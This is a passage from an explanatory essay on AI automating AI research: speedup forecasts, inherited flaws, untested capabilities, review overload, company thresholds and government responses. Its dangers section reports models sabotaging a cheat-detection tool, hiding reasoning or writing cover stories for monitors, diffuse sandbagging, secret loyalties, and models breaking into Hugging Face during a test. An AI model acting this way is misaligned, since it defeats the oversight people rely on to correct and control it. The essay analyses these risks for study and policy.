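5. Better models will speed researchers up even more, and progress will accelerate again. If this keeps happening, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

Steps 2 and 3 rest on a rough model, and Cotra says that a figure well above or below ten is plausible. The figure of ten is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported, but that number comes from informal Slack polls that they answered with emoji reactions.

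The result depends mainly on step 5. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, a year brings two years' worth of progress. If the pace instead doubles every four months, from 2 to 4 to 8 times the old rate, the year brings about 4.7 years' worth, and the following year would bring far more. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, describes this kind of repeated doubling and sees no strong reason to think research won't speed up further. Linch thinks even a single jump could lead to superhuman AI by 2028 or 2029.

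Step 4 is a reason to doubt step 5. In the standard model, a one-off tenfold boost to labour makes progress jump, but the pace then falls back towards its old level as ideas get harder to find. The pace keeps rising only if each gain in capability adds more research labour than the next gain requires, that is, if r is above 1. We would expect to see a doubled pace at first in either case. Cotra's extrapolation therefore shows how fast progress could be if gains compound, but it isn't separate evidence that they will.

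Forecasts of shorter timelines don't have to assume that gains compound. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, compares several forecasting methods. Its nearer milestone is an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather keep it than the best human research team in the world. If progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, this milestone arrives in July or September 2027, depending on whether the forecast allows for uncertainty in the model's settings. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028. One of the methods, a simple model by Davidson, predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress can keep accelerating by itself.

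Before METR's findings, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's figures imply. The group was right to change a model that had failed so clearly. But it has not worked out why the model failed, so the new predictions deserve less confidence than their precise dates suggest.

Tadepalli thinks the claimed speedup is too large. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. But the survey leaves out any speedup from GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant,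 so the total must be higher than 1.3, though perhaps still far below ten.

He also distinguishes superhuman AI research from superintelligence. An AI might be excellent at improving algorithms but lack the data to learn medicine or diplomacy. METR, whose best evidence was mostly redacted by Anthropic, studied only AI research. This is a serious gap in the one-year forecast. A fast loop would probably help AI learn more from limited data, but it could not supply the results of a drug trial that nobody has run.

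Informed people still disagree, but by less than they used to. Patel (2026) hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

### What each path would look like in data

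The most useful measurement is how long it takes for better methods to halve the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. The months in the first row of this table are based on an assumed first halving time of six months and the same three values of r as before.

| Measurement | Fast path | Slow path | Stalled path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months for each successive halving | 6, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 7.9, 10.4, 13.8 |
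| Capability index, with compute on trend | Bends upward again and again | Straight, perhaps after one bend | Bends, then flattens |
| Better AI researchers on the same chips | Each generation adds a bigger speedup | Each generation adds a similar speedup | New generations add almost nothing |
| Ignition test with successive agents | Each new agent beats the last by more | Each wins by a similar margin | New agents do no better than old ones |

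The fast and slow paths would be hard to tell apart at first. They differ by less than a month after two halvings, and four halvings take 20 months on the fast path and 24 on the slow one. The stalled path needs 38 months for four halvings, so with these values of r, a stall would show up in the data well before an explosion would.

Anthropic's trend has so far bent upward once and then run straight, which fits the slow path and the early part of the other two. A second upward bend while staff and experiment compute stayed on trend would be much stronger evidence of compounding. A return to the old slope would suggest that AI had given research a one-time boost.

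Extra spending could hide a stall, because a company can keep its index rising by buying more chips. A stall could also be temporary. In Burtsev's model, a new type of architecture or training method moves the frontier outwards and can start another period of amplification after the last one has run down.

AI companies could also test how far small experiments can replace large ones. They could train models of several sizes with last year's methods and this year's, then check whether the gains at small sizes predict the gains at large ones. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman discuss the case for publishing data that could settle these questions. Companies have a commercial reason not to publish it, because competitors would learn which methods work.

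## What are the dangers, and what safeguards exist?

Automated AI research could do serious harm even if it never leads to an intelligence explosion. AI systems could pass hidden flaws on to their successors or gain dangerous abilities before anyone has tested for them. People could approve work they can't check, and a company whose research loop runs much faster than its rivals' could gain too much power. The safeguards are mostly rules that AI companies have written for themselves.

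In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities about these scenarios. Twenty of them named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The sample was small, and the university researchers were more skeptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

### A flaw that the source code doesn't show

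The classic example of an inherited flaw is a compiler that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984.

Thompson began with a harmless example. In C, `\v` stands for the character with code 11. Someone has to write the number 11 into the compiler's source once. After that version is compiled, a programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the compiled version can already translate it. The number is then no longer in the source, but each new compiler gets it from the compiler used to build it.

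A malicious programmer can hide a flaw in the same way:

1. The programmer adds two rules to the compiler's source. One recognises the program that checks passwords at login, and makes the compiled version accept a secret extra password. The other recognises the source of the compiler itself, and adds both rules to the compiled version.
2. An ordinary compiler turns this source into C0, which contains both rules.
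3. The programmer deletes the rules from the source and compiles the clean source with C0. C0 recognises it and adds both rules to the new compiler, C1.
4. C1 does the same to C2, and so on for every later version.

The second rule has to reproduce its own text, which it can do in the same way as a program that prints itself. Anyone who reads the source will find nothing wrong. The GCC check described earlier also passes, because C2 and C3 are identical and both contain the rules. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

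David Wheeler showed in 2005 how to detect the trick. We compile the clean source with an unrelated compiler, then use the resulting compiler to compile the clean source again. If C2 has no hidden rules, this second output should match it bit for bit, because both come from compilers that translate code the same way. Otherwise the two will differ, unless the unrelated compiler happens to contain the same hidden rules.

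### Do models inherit flaws too?

A language model can influence its successor by writing training examples, grading answers, editing the training code or designing the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, points out in its *Technical primer* that each generation has more influence on the next as AI systems do a larger share of the work.

An experiment published in 2025 showed that a model's traits can pass through training data that looks as clean as Thompson's source code did. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Training on lists from a model with harmful tendencies passed on some of those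 tendencies too.

The second model picked up the first model's habits only when both started from the same or very similar weights. In that case, training the second model to reproduce the first model's numbers also moves it towards the first model's other habits. A second model from a different family did not pick up the preference for owls. A company that trains a successor from new random weights should therefore be safer from this hidden transmission, but the successor can still learn bad habits that are visible in its training examples.

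A model might also weaken the checks on the next one. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tests where cheating worked. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the code in 12% of attempts. If that happened unnoticed during real AI development, the damaged detector would let the next model get away with more cheating. The researchers set up the conditions deliberately, so 12% is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

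The comparison with Thompson's compiler is weaker in other respects. His compiler copies its rules exactly, while training copies habits imperfectly, and a new model also learns from a lot of text that no earlier model wrote. If each generation passes on half of a bias, only an eighth of it remains after three generations. But a bias that raises test scores can grow, because companies keep the models that score best. If it becomes 10% stronger in each generation, it is about a third stronger after three.

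It is also much harder to show that a model is uncompromised than to show this for a compiler. Wheeler's test works because an uncompromised compiler always turns the same source into the same output. Two uncompromised training runs can produce quite different weights, so a difference is not evidence of tampering. A company could borrow part of his method by having an unrelated model write or grade some of the training data and checking whether the successor behaves differently. The owl experiment suggests that this would help against hidden signals, but not against mistakes that both families of model make.

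### Capabilities that arrive before the tests

Suppose a company takes four months to design safety tests for a model, run them and build protections against any dangers found. At the old pace of progress, its newest internal model will be four months ahead of the tested one by then. If research runs four times as fast, the newest model will be ahead by what used to be 16 months of progress, and it may have abilities that the tests never covered.

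*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in METR's latest tests of public models, the skills needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to assess. Anthropic's best tests of research tasks have the same problem. Safeguards can also fail without being noticed. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report.

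The most serious public warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that this caught OpenAI's officials unaware. The company immediately stopped research cluster jobs in which its most advanced models might run code, according to Yicai's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026).

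On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold, though smaller runs and evaluations continued. The break-in was one reason, and another was that tests had indicated that the forthcoming Astra model might have "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in OpenAI's safety rules. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was rewriting those rules as a result.

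This incident is evidence that a company can lose control of a model during a test meant to measure the model's danger. Nobody has shown that automated research caused the incident, but an automated research loop gives models many more chances to run code on company systems, so a faulty barrier matters more.

### Work that people can no longer check

An engineer at Anthropic who spent four hours a week reviewing other people's code in 2024 would need 32 hours to review today's eightfold volume with the same care. Few people have that much time, so they read less closely, rely on tests or ask another model to do the review. That model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the code, just as models often miss errors when they judge their own answers.

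Research decisions are harder to check than code. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the experiments and AI systems running them. AISI likewise finds that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. But people who choose between projects from summaries written by agents have less control than their role implies, particularly if nobody has time to look at the experiments.

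Companies have relied partly on reading the reasoning that models write before acting. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that this safeguard is becoming less useful. Her sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it rewards any behaviour that gets a high score, including bypassing a safety barrier.

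Mills spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how senior they were or whether they had seen the same evidence. Even so, Anthropic's alignment lead had already written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe."

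Automatic monitoring can replace some of the missing human attention. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews agents' activity afterwards from barriers that act beforehand, such as sandboxes, protection for model weights and review of code changes. How well these work depends on how many steps a harmful plan needs. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions. If a single undetected action can cause a disaster, ten attempts have a 40% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. But if a plan needs ten harmful actions, the chance that all ten escape detection is about one in ten trillion. In either case, people have to act on the first alarm.

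These figures hold only if harmful actions look different from harmless ones. Anthropic also considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly poor work across many tasks. A model could slow down safety research by suggesting mediocre experiments for months, and no single suggestion would look suspicious.

### What if one company pulls ahead?

AI companies used to benefit from their best models mainly by selling access to them. If a model greatly speeds up research, a company may gain more by keeping it to itself. Suppose one company leads another by three months, and its best internal model doubles its pace of progress while the rival's stays the same. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress and the rival 12, so the gap has grown to 15 months. The leader can then use its better models to widen the gap further.

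Safety concerns could also lead companies to keep future frontier models for internal use. According to Mills, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this. It would stop outside criminals from using the models, but a few companies would have abilities that nobody else could study or match. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research models for themselves.

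A large lead becomes dangerous when a few people can use it to escape normal limits on their power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in 2025 that coup leaders have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need by doing the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. They worried especially about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person's interests while appearing to serve everyone's. A secretly loyal model could help build the same loyalty into its successors, much as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor.

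There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would keep growing. Rivals hire each other's staff, study released products and read published papers, and the leader will run out of easy improvements first. In Davidson and colleagues' scenario, whoever has a fast research loop must also get AI systems into armies or governments, where other people can object. Of the four dangers, this one has the least direct evidence so far, but it would probably be the hardest to reverse.

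### The case for staying calm

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued early in 2026 that automating AI research doesn't have to change the world dramatically. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he imagines an AI company with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 look for efficiency gains within the current approach and 200 investigate new ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said such companies improve their efficiency by about 400% a year.

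If automated researchers found ten times as many improvements, that rate would rise from 400% to 4,000%. Ball thinks this is unlikely, since the human researchers may already have been finding most of the practical gains. He thinks AI might only double the rate, or raise it by a fifth to 480%. The 200 people looking for new approaches would benefit too, but some of their ideas would need data from the physical world, which automated research can't supply. People would also still have to negotiate over who gets the chips.

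Ball suggests that even a dramatic acceleration in AI progress might feel to the public like more of the same. He compares the public to a bystander who watches one sports car go by at 200 miles an hour and then another at 300. The bystander may hardly notice the difference, though it is huge for anyone inside. He also describes another possibility, in which the car learns to fly, and says nobody knows which is closer to the truth. He wants policymakers to take the matter seriously without theatrics, using "the comparatively dull idioms of technocratic policymaking".

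Later evidence fits the middle of Ball's range or somewhat above it, since Cotra thinks algorithms at Anthropic are improving two to three times as fast as before. Mowshowitz, writing about METR's findings rather than Ball's essay, is far gloomier. He sees no clear bottleneck and expects that full automation will probably kill everyone if it comes as quickly as a simple extrapolation suggests, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that companies could stop.

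Mowshowitz's argument from fast research to human extinction depends on further assumptions. The resulting systems would have to pursue something harmful, be able to overpower human resistance and escape detection until it was too late. Ball is right that speed guarantees none of this. The strongest part of his argument, diminishing returns, is a reason to expect slower progress, but two of the dangers don't depend on fast progress. Whenever AI does most of the work, a model can pass on a flaw and people can approve work they don't understand, even if research moves no faster than it did in 2024. Scribner similarly says that crossing the threshold of self-improvement isn't dangerous by itself but could be if humans also lost control.

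### Could safety research speed up as well?

Automated researchers can work on safety too. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes having Claude train models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, meaning behaviour its developers don't want, such as deception, flattery or violating people's privacy. Claude took them one at a time, repeatedly searching the literature, proposing methods and data, and training a model. For all ten, it found changes that improved scores on the target benchmarks without making the models less capable.

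This result is promising because safety research has been short of people, and each fix would otherwise have taken somebody's time. But benchmarks only cover failures that researchers already know how to recognise. For example, a model could do well on all three benchmarks that measured privacy violations and still reveal private information in a situation they don't include. Anthropic acknowledges that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

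Capabilities research is easier to score than safety research. Researchers can confirm that an agent made training faster by timing it, but to confirm that an agent made a model more honest, they have to find out how the model behaves when its input gives no sign that anyone will check. If automation speeds up whatever is easiest to score, it will tend to favour capabilities unless companies deliberately give safety research a larger share of their chips and staff.

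Using Claude to correct other models could also spread flaws, because a mistaken idea of good behaviour in Claude could pass to every model it corrects. Automated safety research is therefore best used for tasks whose results someone can check without trusting the agent, such as finding a security hole, writing a proof about a program or producing an example of a model misbehaving.

### What companies have promised

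Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published safety rules with thresholds for automated AI research. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind definitions below are from their 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Threshold | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at least twice as fast as before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Not met in August, according to Anthropic; "may imminently" be met, in its later share filing |
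| OpenAI, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | GPT-5.6 below it; framework under revision since August |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Not reached |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon |
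| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon |

The thresholds differ. A company that became twice as fast because of AI would meet Anthropic's test but fall far short of the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical level. It's unclear whether it would meet Google DeepMind's, which uses the word "substantially" without giving a number. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that the Gemini 4 Argon model card lists both levels as not reached, and gives roughly a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report reaching one by late 2027.

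The actions a company must take after crossing a threshold matter at least as much as the threshold's definition. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires strong security at the High level and, at the Critical level, a halt to further development until the company has worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic had a similar commitment never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". The new policy commits Anthropic to openness about risks and to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

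Anthropic also limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help with AI research, but later withdrew the limits. Such limits are hard to design because the code for training a small medical model looks much like the code for training a powerful general one. They also do little about a company's internal loop if its researchers have unrestricted models.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's current test took effect in July 2026. As Cotra explains it, two things must be true:

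1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this definition is more detailed than the company's earlier ones. The detail helps, but the measurement is still uncertain. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold, and its plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 extends from below it to above it. Careful people could therefore reasonably disagree for months about whether the first condition is met.

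The second condition is also open to disagreement. On METR's guess about AI's share, Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI, so AI would have made it about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.2), which is less than double. But the rule doesn't clearly require AI to cause the whole doubling, and its words "expects" and "plausibly" favour an early warning over a late one.

Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR was more cautious in its review of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered models up to 15 July. It found it plausible that these models had crossed the early-warning line, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These judgements are compatible because the threshold measures the speed of research, and a model can speed up research a great deal without being able to cause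 a catastrophe.

METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. If it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before research became fully automated. The July threshold doesn't require full automation, so it covers that case.

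In a separate METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's safeguards or training were enough to explain the low risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This is worrying because Anthropic's models are quickly becoming more capable, which weakens the main reason for thinking the risk is low.

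Their review was also fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much better access for its later assessment of research speed, but could not publish much of what it saw. No outside evaluator has had both full access and full freedom to publish.

### What governments have asked for

Governments have mostly asked for information. Several of the people calling for it point out that companies hold nearly all the useful data and are themselves struggling to interpret it. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* argues that policymakers should first demand more data on how much research AI is already doing. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from the Georgetown University policy centre CSET, draws on an expert workshop to identify new evidence that could help settle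 disagreements about how far automation will go. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also favoured openness, but they were divided on whether governments should set firm "red lines".

AISI's primer, published on 30 November 2026, warns that faster research could bring forward abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that progress could move faster than people can measure risks and build protections. AISI also accepts that research might slow down. The primer sets out actions that developers could take and evidence that would help governments and the public keep track.

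Besides the records of staff and experiment compute discussed earlier, governments would need to know how often human reviewers reject an AI system's work and how many deliberately planted faults they catch. If a company's reviewers approve nearly everything, its models might be excellent, or the reviewers might be too tired to notice faults. Checking how many planted faults they catch would help to tell which.

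On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the Prime Minister's Office said it would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. A shared principle could make later rules easier to negotiate, but "control" will need a definition, because a person who can switch off a system without knowing what it is doing has only very limited control.

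The US Congress could use its existing powers to subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers evidence that the public can't see. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed this, and Mowshowitz supports it. New legislation is less certain to help. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, a variation on the proposed Frontier Act. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no new law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

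### Who would agree to pause?

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would support a pause in AI development if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries," agreed to stop under the same conditions. Nolan thought such an agreement unlikely while the companies were competing to sell shares to the public. Some critics distrust Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of using safety to get rules that would hold back its rivals. Anthropic denies this.

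The condition follows from Kaplan's argument that stopping alone achieves little. If one of two equal competitors stops for six months, the other, which may be less careful, gains six months. But if every company waits for the others, nobody stops, even if all of them would prefer a pause. A company also gives up very little by promising to join a pause that nobody has organised. Amodei repeated the call to slow down in September, and OpenAI's chief scientist later proposed limits for the whole industry, so the two leading companies at least agree in public that a common limit could be useful.

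OpenAI's pause in August shows that a company can stop some training on its own when the danger is specific and immediate. It also shows how limited such a pause can be, since most of this one lasted two weeks and smaller runs continued. OpenAI has since adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed a recent model's pretraining to improve security.

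Even a pause on all large training runs would leave much of the research loop running. Agents could still rewrite harnesses and test new training methods on small models, so companies might resume large runs with much better methods than they had when they stopped. An agreement to stop the loop would have to limit experiments as well, which would be harder to enforce because thousands of small experiments are easier to hide than one enormous training run.
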